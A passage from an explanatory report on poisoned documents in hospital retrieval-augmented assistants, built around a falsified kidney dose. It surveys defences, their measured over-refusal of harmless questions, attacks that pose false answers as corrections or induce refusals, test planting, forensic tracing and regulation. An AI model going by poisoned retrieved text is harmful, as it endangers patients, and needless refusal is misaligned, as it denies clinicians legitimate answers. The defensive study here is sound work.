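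Xiang and colleagues are clear about the main condition: the useful genuine passages have to outnumber the malicious ones. An in-place edit at Eastmere could easily break it. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about belmacillin and only the altered one contains the kidney dose. The other nine each produce "I don't know", and RobustRAG leaves those answers out of the count. A keyword then survives if it appears in at least μ answers, where

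μ = min(α × n, β)

Here n is the number of passages that produced an answer, α is a setting between 0 and 1, and β is a whole number of at least 1. If the altered passage is the only one that produced an answer (n = 1), the threshold is at most 1 and each of the passage's keywords has a count of exactly 1, so the false dose is accepted with no other dose to compare it against.

Counting "I don't know" as a vote would not solve the problem, because the assistant would then refuse to give the genuine dose as well as the altered one. Patil tested a reconstruction of RobustRAG on altered government figures, and it missed 88 of 100. Only 12 of the 1,012 passages in the store were about government figures.

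Voting makes more sense for questions that several independent documents answer, such as the maximum dose of a common painkiller. Even then, five passages from one supplier's feed should not count as five votes, because one break-in could change them all.

### Removing passages that do not fit

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later defence, looks for outlying passages before the main model receives anything. A separate, smaller model processes the question alone and then with each passage, and the software records how each passage shifts that model's internal numbers. The software subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds a central point among the remainders. It then sends the main model the passages closest to that point, up to half of the total.

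RAGSentinel worked well on general questions when one passage in ten was poisoned. On one set, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 38% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B with no defence, 6% with RobustRAG and 3% with RAGSentinel. But RAGSentinel also discarded useful passages, and on another set it lowered the same model's accuracy without any attack from 86% to 72%. When four or more of the ten passages were poisoned, the attacker's answers outnumbered correct ones.

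RAGSentinel also has a guarantee, but it holds only if false passages are well separated from genuine ones in the smaller model's internal representations. Patil's results make this doubtful for a passage with a changed dose. They are not conclusive, because RAGSentinel measures a passage's effect on a particular question rather than its topic, and Quan and colleagues did not test altered numbers.

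If only one of the ten passages retrieved in a hospital search gives the belmacillin dose, it doesn't fit with the others. The filter may therefore remove it whether or not anyone has altered it.

### Checking passages against what the model already knows

A model that learned the usual dose of a common drug in training can check a document against that knowledge. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines this check with two filters that need less computation. One groups the passages with a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. The other discards passages whose opening words repeat the question too closely, which is a common sign of text written to rank highly in retrieval.

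For the knowledge check, the model first answers the question without documents, then compares each passage separately with that answer. The software drops only passages that strongly contradict the answer and show no sign of being a legitimate update, and it keeps a passage when the model is unsure.

TRIS reduced the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 67% to 3% on one set of general questions and from 87% to 14% on another. The knowledge check helped most when the attacker reworded the poisoned text to avoid the filter on opening words. On the first set, the reworded attack succeeded 32% of the time without the check and 15% with it. The check added 16 to 19 seconds per question, a long wait for a doctor on a ward round. It also discarded some good evidence, especially for questions that needed facts from several documents.

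The model would be unable to judge whether Eastmere's belmacillin dose was correct, so it would keep the altered passage. Dropping uncertain passages would be worse, because the assistant would lose much of the hospital's local policy. The exception for updates is also a weakness, since CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both present the false answer as a recent correction. The check is most useful against an implausible dose of a well-known drug.

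### Choosing a strategy for each question

The router built by Zhang, Zeng and Xin tries to decide for each question whether to rely on the documents or on the model's own knowledge. It works in four steps:

1. The system produces up to five candidate answers. The main model answers from its own knowledge, answers from the retrieved passage, reviews a chain of reasoning if there is one, and reconciles its own knowledge with the outside material. A second model also checks the first answer without seeing the passage.
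2. The second model rates how trustworthy the passage is.
3. The router estimates how likely each candidate is to be right. It bases this on the rating, on how far the candidates agree, and on the main model's confidence. It learned to do so from questions with known answers.
4. If the second model trusts the passage, the router picks one of the answers based on outside material. Otherwise it keeps the model's own answer unless another is clearly better.

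To decide what counts as clearly better, the router gives each candidate a score:

score = estimated gain over the model's own answer − 0.25 × uncertainty

Suppose the model's own answer has an estimated 60% chance of being right, the reconciled answer has a 75% chance, and both estimates have an uncertainty of 0.10. The reconciled answer scores 0.15 − 0.025 = 0.125, and the model's own answer scores 0 − 0.025 = −0.025. The router chooses the reconciled answer because it leads by 0.15, well above the required minimum of 0.02. If the reconciled answer had only a 61% chance of being right, it would lead by 0.01 and the router would keep the model's own answer. The router also rejects any candidate whose uncertainty is above 0.30 or whose score is below −0.05.

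Zhang, Zeng and Xin tested the router on seven sets of medical questions. Two contained false passages, two contained false reasoning, and three were ordinary exams, one of which came with genuine research abstracts. These are some of the results, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the main model:

| Strategy | Main set with false passages | Genuine research abstracts | Average of seven sets | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
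| Model's own knowledge | 86.4% | 48.1% | 75.0% | 48.1% |
| Retrieved passage | 54.7% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 21.7% |
| RobustRAG | 80.9% | 49.8% | 65.5% | 40.2% |
| Astute RAG | 91.1% | 54.8% | 76.3% | 54.8% |
| InstructRAG | 91.1% | 72.2% | 78.0% | 54.6% |
| Router | 88.1% | 70.5% | 78.9% | 69.2% |

Astute RAG always reconciles the model's knowledge with the passage. This protected the model well from false passages, but also made it discount genuine research that it needed. Using the passage every time helped the model use genuine research but left it more easily misled by false passages. The router did reasonably well with both kinds of passage, and its worst result was far better than the worst result of any fixed strategy.

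A majority vote among the same five candidates averaged 75.8%, with a worst result of 59.8%, so the gain didn't come simply from producing more answers.

For a hospital worried about altered guidelines, however, the router's comparison with InstructRAG matters more than the headline figures. InstructRAG, which has the model write out a rationale from the passages before it answers, scored higher than the router on all five sets that did not involve false reasoning, including both sets with false passages. It did worst on false reasoning, which is a different problem from a changed dose in a guideline. On this evidence, the router is no better than InstructRAG at resisting poisoned documents.

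InstructRAG does not always help, either. In tests by Quan and colleagues, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 40% of the time against Mistral 7B on one question set, both with InstructRAG and with no defence. A small model may write a convincing rationale for the false answer. Whichever method a supplier chooses, the buyer needs test results for the model that the product uses.

The router also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. It overturned 4.0% of the answers that the model had got right by itself on the main set with false passages, and 12.9% on a harder set. It averaged 5.8 model calls per question and cost about $7 per thousand questions. That is cheap for a hospital, though the extra calls take time.

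The fallback is a more serious limitation. In uncertain cases, the router returns the model's own answer, which is sensible for exam questions that the model usually gets right but would be a guess for belmacillin. A hospital version should instead decline to give a dose and show the pharmacy's number. The second model would also have trouble with belmacillin, because it is prompted to look for unsafe or misleading evidence, and a model whose training data didn't include the drug has no basis for flagging "400 mg every 8 hours" as unsafe.

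### Filters that helped some models and harmed others

Lee and colleagues tried four simple defences in their MPIB benchmark. The filters in it ran on a small model with 7 billion parameters. Counting the models whose rate of severe harm from poisoned documents went down or up gives this picture:

| Defence | What it does | Less severe harm | No change | More severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter standing instructions | Tells the main model to put its instructions above retrieved text | 5 models | 0 | 8 |
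| Question filter | Removes commands from the user's question | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Document filter | Neutralises instructions in retrieved documents | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Both filters | Adjusts the document filter according to the question | 9 | 2 | 2 |

Some of the changes were large, and they went in both directions. With both filters, the share of MedGemma 27B's answers that were severely harmful fell from 26.6% to 9.4%. With the document filter, the share for MMed-Llama-3-8B rose from 64.1% to 75.0%. Stricter instructions had opposite effects on two small models, reducing the share of answers with moderate or worse harm from 60.9% to 48.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B but raising it from 57.8% to 75.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

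Many of the other changes amount to one or two answers out of 64, and the question filter's results suggest how much is chance. These attacks were in the documents, so a filter on the question should have done very little, but it appeared to help six models and harm four. The document filter and the combination look somewhat better than the question filter, while the stricter instructions look no better.

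The filters can also make an assistant less useful. With both on, Meditron 70B gave severely harmful answers 37.5% of the time, down from 53.1%, but it wrongly refused 33.6% of harmless questions, up from 16.0%. Lee and colleagues describe the filters as diagnostic tools and warn against treating them as finished protection.

The document filter detects instructions, so it isn't designed to catch a sentence that only gives the wrong dosing interval for belmacillin. A hospital that adds one of these filters should compare how often its own model gives harmful answers and how often it refuses to answer with the filter on and off.

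### Knowledge graphs and drug databases as outside references

All the answer-time checks so far depend on the retrieved passages, on what a model learned in training, or on both. An independent reference could help when the passages are wrong and the model's training didn't cover the drug.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) as a reference for checking answers. UMLS combines more than 200 medical vocabularies into a graph of 3.4 million concepts. Their software, FAITH, uses a language model to break an answer into three-part claims, such as "dry cough", "is a symptom of" and "bronchiectasis". It then finds both concepts in the graph, follows the shortest path between them, and scores how well the links along the path support the claim, from −1 to 1.

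Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 questions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with FAITH's scores, much higher than with the older automatic measures in the comparison. FAITH was less good at finding which claim was wrong. Clinicians marked the worst claim in each faulty answer, and FAITH flagged 59% of those claims. About a third of the claims it flagged were not the ones the clinicians had marked. In 84% of the faulty answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims, so a reviewer could at least start with those.

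An earlier study by Alber and colleagues reported better figures for a similar approach, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. They used a biomedical knowledge graph to screen answers from models with poisoned training data. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of its alarms were correct. The second figure would probably be much lower in a hospital where harmful answers are rare, because most of the answers screened would be harmless.

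Graphs of this kind have several weaknesses as a check on altered guidelines:

- A claim with three parts has no obvious place for "400 mg every 24 hours if creatinine clearance is below 30".
- FAITH skips claims about concepts that are not in the graph. A new drug or a purely local rule would go unchecked.
- An answer that leaves out the penicillin warning may contain only true claims, and so get a good score.
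- The overall score is an average. If nine claims score 0.8 and one dangerous claim scores −0.8, the answer still gets 0.64. A hospital should look at the lowest score instead.

The graph itself also needs protection. When Zhou and colleagues deleted a fifth of the concepts or added false links, the results got worse.

A drug database is better for checking doses, because it can hold limits for each drug and patient group. The check can also be an ordinary program with fixed rules, which persuasive wording can't influence. Suppose a database from another supplier limits belmacillin to 600 mg a day when creatinine clearance is below 30. The dose in the altered answer comes to 1,200 mg a day, so the program withholds the answer and shows the pharmacy's phone number.

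To do this, the program needs the patient's kidney function. The normal dose for other adults is 400 mg every 8 hours, so a check that used only the general limit would approve it for the 80-year-old woman with a clearance of 25. The program should take the clearance from the question or the patient record, and prompt the doctor for it if it is in neither. It should also check for penicillin allergy independently of the guideline, so that a warning deleted from the guideline still appears beside the answer.

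The dose limits should not come from the same feed as the guidelines. The program should also warn the doctor when it can't find a drug, because many systems pass anything they can't find without a warning.

No outside database can confirm a dose that Eastmere's committee chose for local reasons. The hospital could check those doses against a short table that the pharmacy keeps in a separate system, with different people holding the edit rights. A pharmacist would copy each dose from the committee's signed minutes rather than from the guideline. Keeping such a table for all 1,200 guidelines would be a lot of work, but it seems well worth doing for the few dozen drugs where a moderate overdose can kill.

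## Testing the system and removing a poisoned document

A hospital with several of these checks in place still doesn't know how often its assistant would repeat an altered dose, because the published rates come from other models and documents. Eastmere can measure its own rate by altering guidelines in a copy of the system that no doctor uses.

### Planting alterations in a copy

The test copy needs the same model, prompts, filters and index settings as the live assistant, but a separate document store, cache and logins, and no link to patient records. The altered passages could harm patients if they reached the live system, so testers should record the hash of each one, set the live system to raise an alarm if any of those hashes appears, and delete the copy after testing.

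The test should include the kinds of change that people and software tend to miss:

- a new dosing interval in the kidney line
- a lower kidney limit, with the dose unchanged
- a missing penicillin warning
- a second guideline that contradicts the first
- a changed passage behind an intact PDF

For each alteration, testers put the same question, worded as real users would ask it, to an unaltered copy of the system and to the altered one. If both give a wrong dose, something other than the alteration caused the error. Testers also record whether the system retrieved the altered passage and whether the false dose appeared on the screen, so they know which step to fix. Deleting a penicillin warning has harmed the answer if only the unaltered copy mentions penicillin.

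### Why one rate is not enough

An assistant that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero. These invented results show how misleading that figure can be by itself:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 6% | 1% |
| Refusal rate, altered guidelines | 70% | 81% |
| Refusal rate, unaltered guidelines | 4% | 64% |
| Clean accuracy | 88% | 31% |

A is the better product. A supplier could advertise B as six times safer, but doctors would stop using it within a week. A also refuses most questions about altered guidelines, but declining to answer is usually the best response when an in-place edit has removed the correct dose. Refusals are a problem mainly when the guideline is unaltered, so the refusal rates for altered and unaltered guidelines need separate rows.

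An attacker may also want the system to refuse to answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine attacks, four of which aimed to cause refusals. Without defences, those four succeeded 69% to 100% of the time. Testers who counted every refusal as a successful defence would have judged these attacks harmless.

### How many trials

Suppose that Eastmere runs 300 trials and the assistant never gives a false dose. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

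p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If none of 300 trials fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With 60 trials the bound is about 5%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. At 40 relevant questions a week, a 1% failure rate would show a doctor a false dose about once every two and a half weeks.

This bound holds only if the trials are independent. Thirty alterations with ten phrasings each make 300 questions, but an assistant that resists one phrasing of an alteration will probably resist the other nine. In the worst case, the 300 questions count as only 30 trials, and the bound is nearly 10%. Testing more alterations is therefore better than testing more phrasings.

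The bound also applies only to alterations like those in the test, whereas a real attacker can choose the one that works best. It holds only for the configuration that Eastmere tested, so if the supplier changes the model, the hospital has to repeat the test.

### Control questions on the live system

Hospitals can also ask the live assistant questions with known answers every night. This tests the whole system, including the cache and the graph, but covers very few recommendations. If the guidelines contain 4,000 recommendations and Eastmere has 200 control questions, each about a different recommendation, the chance that one random alteration affects a tested recommendation is 200 / 4,000 = 5%.

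Repeating the same 200 questions every night doesn't raise that figure. Asking a different 200 each night would cover everything in 20 nights, but somebody would have to write 4,000 questions and keep the answers up to date. The test can still miss an alteration that one of the questions covers, because the assistant may not retrieve the altered passage that night, or may retrieve it and not use it.

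Comparing hashes covers every file, and every passage and embedding too if the manifest lists them. However, it misses approved changes, including a false dose that the publishers signed. The two methods therefore catch different faults:

| Fault | Hash comparison | 200 control questions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes one stored passage | Finds it | At most a 5% chance |
| Publishers approve a false dose | Misses it | At most a 5% chance, if the expected answer comes from an independent source |
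| Someone plants a false answer in the cache | Misses it, unless the check covers the cache | Finds it only if a question triggers that cached answer |
| A model update makes answers omit warnings | Misses it | Very likely finds it, because many answers change |

Eastmere should do both and use the 200 questions about the drugs that can do the most harm. The expected answers should come from the committee's minutes and list any warning that must appear. Editors shouldn't be able to see the questions, since an insider who knew them could alter something they don't test.

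### What to do when a dose is wrong

Suppose that a pharmacist reports the false kidney dose for belmacillin. The response should follow this order, and each step depends on records that the system made before anything went wrong:

| Step | What staff do | What the system must already have logged |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend | Stop answers about belmacillin and bypass the cache | Which documents, passages and cached answers concern the drug |
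| 2. Preserve | Copy the store, index, graph, cache and logs, and hash the copies | Edits, sign-ins and direct database writes, with times |
| 3. Identify | Find the passage behind the answer | The question, the answer, the model version, and the identifier and hash of each retrieved passage |
| 4. Widen | Find everything from the same source or account | The source, uploader, approver and account for each passage and edit |
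| 5. Remove | Withdraw the false text and restore the approved edition | Past editions, with their hashes |
| 6. Rebuild | Make new passages, embeddings and graph entries, and empty the caches | Which derived copies came from which file, and in which build |
| 7. Retest | Repeat the reported question and related ones | Questions, expected answers and earlier test results |
| 8. Look back | Find the affected answers and patients | The user, time and patient for each answer, including answers from the cache |

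Suspension comes first because it protects patients immediately without deleting anything. Staff should not empty the cache at that point because it may hold the only copy of what doctors read. For the same reason, they should copy everything before deleting the false document.

An attacker may delete the poisoned document before investigators find it. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's shared files. After they deleted a false sales report, Copilot briefly kept repeating its figures and citing a link that no longer opened. If Eastmere logged only the link to a deleted document, investigators couldn't establish what the doctor had read.

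Deleted embeddings sometimes survive on disk, which may help investigators. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) recovered them from the raw index files of three implementations of a common search index. The implementations had only marked the records as deleted. Recovering embeddings this way is a poor substitute for having a snapshot, and anyone who must destroy the data completely has to do more than delete the records.

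### Tracing the answer to a passage

If the log lists the passages used to generate the answer, a pharmacist can compare them with edition 4 in a few minutes. If there is no such log, or there are many bad answers, software can help.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

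1. It retrieves the usual number of passages for the question, say five.
2. A language model judges each passage separately. The prompt asks whether the passage pushes towards the reported answer, whatever the truth of the matter.
3. The software sets aside the passages that do, retrieves replacements, and repeats the process until it has five that don't.

The tests of RAGForensics used three attacks on three general question collections, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly, missing at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. Accuracy stayed above 96% when the attacker included the correct answer in the poisoned text to disguise it.

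It did much worse against the four attacks that try to make the system refuse to answer. In tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, it missed 54% to 87% of those poisoned texts in two collections, apparently because instructions in the texts misled the model that was judging them. After everything it had flagged was removed, as staff would do, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time across five collections.

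Their successor, RAGOrigin, relies less on one model's judgement. It first decides how far down the ranking to search, by giving the model successive groups of passages until half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each passage u in that range:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and GC measures how likely that model is to produce the wrong answer from the passage. The software puts all three on a common scale, averages them into one score, splits the passages into two groups by score, and labels the higher-scoring group poisoned.

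RAGOrigin missed at most about 1% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged up to 3% of genuine ones. After the flagged texts were removed, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. Each rate comes from 100 wrong answers, so by the arithmetic above, even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

Neither study used medical text or in-place edits. Both methods would probably find a changed kidney dose, because the altered passage leads the assistant to the false answer. They would probably miss a deleted penicillin warning, because no passage contains text that leads the assistant to omit it. To find the deletion, someone has to compare the passages with the approved edition.

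Finding the passage also doesn't prove that anyone attacked the system. RAGForensics tests for this by removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, its developers conclude that the error had another cause, such as something false the model learned in training. Eastmere could safely conclude this only with the cache off and the graph rebuilt, because a cached answer or the old graph could bring the false dose back. An outdated edition would also look like poison on this test, so staff need the provenance record to tell the two apart.

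### Looking up the source instead

Tracing takes less guesswork if the system recorded each passage's origin when it arrived. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) built a prototype that stores a signed record of every passage's source, web address, hash and time of arrival. One index maps each hash to its source, and another maps each source to every passage it supplied.

They compared the three systems on 1,000 passages, half of them poisoned, using a small local model for the two that need one:

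| | RAGtrap | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 0.08 milliseconds | 1.7 seconds | 64.5 milliseconds |
| Model requests | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Poisoned passages found | Does not judge | 96% | 100% |
| Clean passages wrongly flagged | Does not judge | 13% | 1% |

An answer at Eastmere draws on about five passages, so even RAGForensics would need less than ten seconds. Speed therefore matters less than what each method determines. RAGtrap identifies who supplied a passage, while the other two estimate whether the passage caused the wrong answer, and a hospital may need both kinds of information.

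The lookup works only on exact text, so an investigator who copies a sentence from the assistant's answer will often find nothing. Logging passage identifiers avoids this problem because the investigator can then fetch the stored text. RAGtrap traced 99% of the poisoned passages when the text was unchanged, 69% when the researchers had rewritten about 30% of them, and 50% when they had rewritten half. The 1% it missed when the text was unchanged were passages that two sources had supplied in identical form, for which RAGtrap returns no source.

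Knowing the source also allows more precise removal. Kapelinski and Kreutz built 206 documents that mixed genuine and poisoned passages. Deleting whole documents removed 1,290 passages, 52% of them genuine, while deleting by source removed only the 618 poisoned passages.

For guidelines, though, removing individual passages can be dangerous. Suppose the kidney limit is in a separate passage, and staff delete that passage because someone altered it. The store still contains the ordinary dose of 400 mg every 8 hours, which for the 80-year-old woman is the overdose the attacker wanted. Staff should instead withdraw the whole guideline and restore the approved edition.

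RAGtrap also assumes that whoever runs the store is honest, so it doesn't cover an insider with the same write access. If an insider altered a guideline before it entered the store, RAGtrap would still record the antimicrobial committee as its source, and revoking that source would delete every infection guideline in the hospital. Eastmere has to search by account instead. For a stolen account, that means reviewing every edit made since the owner was last known to control it. Most of those edits will be the owner's real work, so a second person should check each one before anybody reverses it.

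### Why withdrawing the file is not enough

*資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination"; Eric, 2026) describes a small experiment with an invented refund policy. The approved version allowed refunds for 30 days, and an unapproved version allowed 180. The system still retrieved the unapproved version in all five runs after Eric withdrew it, but in none after the searchable copy was rebuilt.

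The result was almost inevitable because the retriever read only the searchable copy, which had not been updated. The store held a single policy, and the search used keywords rather than embeddings. The experiment demonstrates the fault clearly but does not measure how common it is.

The Copilot study is better evidence, since it tested a commercial product. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that deleted information stayed in Copilot's answers for an average of 42 to 183 seconds, depending on what they had deleted. This happened because Copilot searched an index that it refreshed only periodically. The product may have changed in the two years since then. A delay of a few minutes would matter little in most hospitals, but an assistant that rebuilds its index every night could keep recommending a withdrawn dose all day.

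Deletion seems to work once it reaches the index. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records 270 times across five vector databases and search libraries, waiting a few seconds where a service needed time to catch up. No deleted record appeared among the next 40 results. They also report a lasting "drift" in what the system retrieves after a deletion, but this is weak evidence that anything harmful remained. They measured drift by comparing results before and after the deletion, and any deletion changes the results because another passage moves up to fill the gap. The drift was the same after a full rebuild without the record.

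Eastmere should build a fresh index from the approved files, switch the assistant to it, and then empty the caches. It should also rebuild the whole graph, since the false dose may survive in the graph's descriptions. It should label backups with a warning, since restoring one could bring back the poisoned content.

False information can also remain in documents that people wrote using the assistant's answers. At Eastmere, a doctor might have pasted the false dose into a handover template in a connected folder. Searching for "400 mg every 8 hours" will find hundreds of correct uses, so staff should start with documents that mention both belmacillin and kidney function and date from after the alteration.

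### Checking that it has gone

In the retest, testers start with the doctor's original question, then rephrase it and ask about related doses. They should check the retrieved passages as well as the answers, because a model can give the right dose while the false passage is still in its prompt.

*HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark for the memories of AI agents, has scoring rules that would suit this purpose. An agent fails if it reveals a deleted value, even while explaining that the value is gone. When changing one value alters others that depend on it, the agent must give only the new ones. For belmacillin, an answer that gave both "every 24 hours" and "every 8 hours" for the same patient would fail. The chief pharmacist should lift the suspension only after the assistant has passed.

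### Finding the patients

Tracing patients comes last in the table because the full list depends on the earlier steps, but patients still taking the wrong dose need to be found before the rebuild. As soon as the pharmacist knows which dose is false, a colleague should search the prescribing system for everyone with a creatinine clearance below 30 who is on belmacillin every 8 hours. If the alteration removed an allergy warning, the colleague should search instead for patients with a penicillin allergy who received the drug.

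The complete look-back starts with the first index build that contained the altered passage, which may be later than the edit itself. It ends when the last cached copy of the false answer disappeared. If that period was eight weeks, the invented rates from earlier give these numbers:

| What staff look for | Number | Record they need |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that depended on the kidney line | 320 | Questions and times |
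| Questions for which the system retrieved the altered passage | 288 | Passage identifiers |
| Answers with the false dose | 144 | Full text of each answer |
| Decisions based on those answers | 72 | Prescriptions and the patient's identity |

If the doctor opened the assistant from a patient's record, the patient's identity can be in the log. Otherwise staff have to identify the patient by matching the doctor and the time with prescriptions, and sometimes by asking the doctor.

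The prescribing search is necessary even with perfect logs. A doctor who learned the false dose from the assistant in March may have used it again in April without asking, and a colleague may have copied it from the handover template. The assistant's logs would not show those patients. A clinician then has to review each case, since some patients will be unharmed and others may need a blood test that day. The hospital may also have a legal duty to report what happened.

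These steps require the assistant's logs. The faulty lead-test alert in Boston lasted 850 days, so a hospital that deletes logs after 90 days could lose nearly nine tenths of the relevant logs in a similar case. The logs contain patient information, which is a good reason to restrict who can read them. Nobody who can edit guidelines should be able to change or delete the logs.

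## What laws and standards require

Most of the controls described so far are voluntary. The laws that come closest to requiring them cover patient data or medical devices. A hospital's guideline is neither, though the assistant that quotes it may be a medical device.

### United States

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors who handle patient data for them. Its integrity standard requires them to protect electronic health information about identifiable patients from improper alteration or destruction. Changing "every 24 hours" to "every 8 hours" in a guideline doesn't alter any patient's data, so the standard probably doesn't apply. The stricter version that the government proposed in January 2025 was also about patient data.

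HIPAA covers doctors' questions about identifiable patients and the logs that store them. It also requires audit controls on any system that contains this data. A hospital could reasonably extend those controls to guideline edits in the same system, but an auditor who asks only for HIPAA evidence (a risk analysis, access records and integrity checks on patient data) may never look at the guidelines.

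The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the product and its manufacturer. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January 2026, explains which software falls outside the legal definition of a device. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not process medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, which can include clinical guidelines.
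- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

An assistant that links each dose to a guideline may well meet the fourth condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces the wording, which covers whether the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation but not whether that basis is authentic. A poisoned system could still produce the evidence for this exemption, which is a statement of intended use and a display of sources.

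The exemption also removes the product from the FDA's cybersecurity rules. Those rules require the manufacturer of a device that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components. The agency's guidance also recommends threat modelling, security tests and integrity checks on incoming data. A guideline upload is incoming data, so a buyer should ask whether the supplier's threat model includes the document store. The component list won't show this because it lists only software.

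### European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal provision on data poisoning. It binds providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them. The Act's robustness and cybersecurity duties don't apply to other systems, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act defines data poisoning as an attack on the training data. Eastmere's guidelines are not training data, but the article also requires the provider to protect the system against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its outputs, and against inputs designed to make the model err. An altered passage could come under either requirement, but it is doubtful whether a pharmacist with legitimate edit rights is an "unauthorised third party". The data-quality rules in Article 10 don't cover the guidelines, since they apply to data for training, validation and testing.

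The European Union's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most clinical assistants that count as high-risk will fall under the later date.

The same regulation may weaken Article 15 for medical products before the article takes effect. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, and it may then limit the AI Act's requirements. Products already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Adding a guideline is presumably not a design change, so an older assistant could receive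 new documents every week and remain exempt.

The European Commission (2025) separately proposed revising the rules on medical devices and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to the text quoted by CPME (2026), the association of European doctors, the proposal would move medical devices from Section A of that list to Section B, where Article 15 does not apply directly. The July regulation moved only machinery, so medical devices stayed in Section A.

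The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), already applies to manufacturers and, in part, to hospitals that build devices for their own use. Software that informs treatment decisions for individual patients is usually a device in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it. This requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. A plain search tool for a library of guidelines may not be a device.

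If the assistant is a medical device, its manufacturer must manage information-security risks and state what protection the software needs against unauthorised access. The manufacturer would show this with a risk file, test results and instructions for the hospital. The regulation does not mention document stores, but a manufacturer that invites hospitals to upload guidelines would find it hard to argue that a bad upload was unforeseeable.

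The EU law most likely to cover Eastmere's store directly is NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that member states implement through national laws. It binds medium-sized and large healthcare providers and covers the information systems they use for their services, whether or not the data concern patients. To show compliance, a hospital could produce a risk assessment that covers the guideline folders, a record of who can edit them, and evidence of security checks on the suppliers of its feeds.

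### United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) classifies software by its intended purpose. Software that applies automated reasoning, such as a dose calculation, to a patient's case is usually a medical device, while software that only provides reference information for a professional may not be.

Within a minute, an assistant like Eastmere's can answer a reference question, such as "What is the dose of belmacillin?", and give advice about a patient, in reply to "What should I give a woman of 80 with a clearance of 25?" The supplier decides what intended purpose to declare. In *RAG for guideline retrieval in UK clinical practice*, the supplier iatroX describes its product as a tool for education and reference, not live advice about patients, and warns that tools with patient-specific recommendations may be medical devices. An auditor should compare the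 declared purpose with the questions in the log.

SmartGuideline's place in the AI Airlock suggests that the MHRA regards guideline retrieval as a possible medical device, but taking part in the trial is not approval. A supplier that mentions its participation should still be able to show its device registration and safety evidence.

In England, two NHS standards on clinical risk apply more directly to the document store. Whether or not the software is a medical device, DCB0129 binds the manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 binds the organisations that deploy it. Under DCB0160, the hospital needs a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a written safety case. The possibility that a guideline in the store has been altered belongs in that log, along with the controls that reduce the risk. However, the hospital must identify its own hazards, so a safety officer unaware of poisoning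 could complete the required documents without considering it.

### Voluntary guidance on retrieval

Voluntary guidance is more specific. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice, released the 2026 edition of its ten main risks for language-model applications in August. OWASP (2026) based it partly on thousands of real security incidents. Three of its entries matter for an assistant like Eastmere's, and Eric explains how they differ:

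| Entry | What it covers | Example at Eastmere |
|---|---|---|
| LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning | False content that enters the data the system trusts and stays there | A changed kidney dose |
| LLM09, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Manipulated similarity, search filters or separation between users | A changed embedding that hides the penicillin warning |
| LLM01, Prompt Injection | Retrieved text that tries to change the model's task | A hidden line that tells the model to omit warnings |

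The entry on embeddings ranked eighth in OWASP's 2025 list, and its scope did not change in 2026, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends fine-grained access controls, trusted and verified sources, and regular audits of the knowledge base for poisoning. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the hospital to decide what counts as verified.

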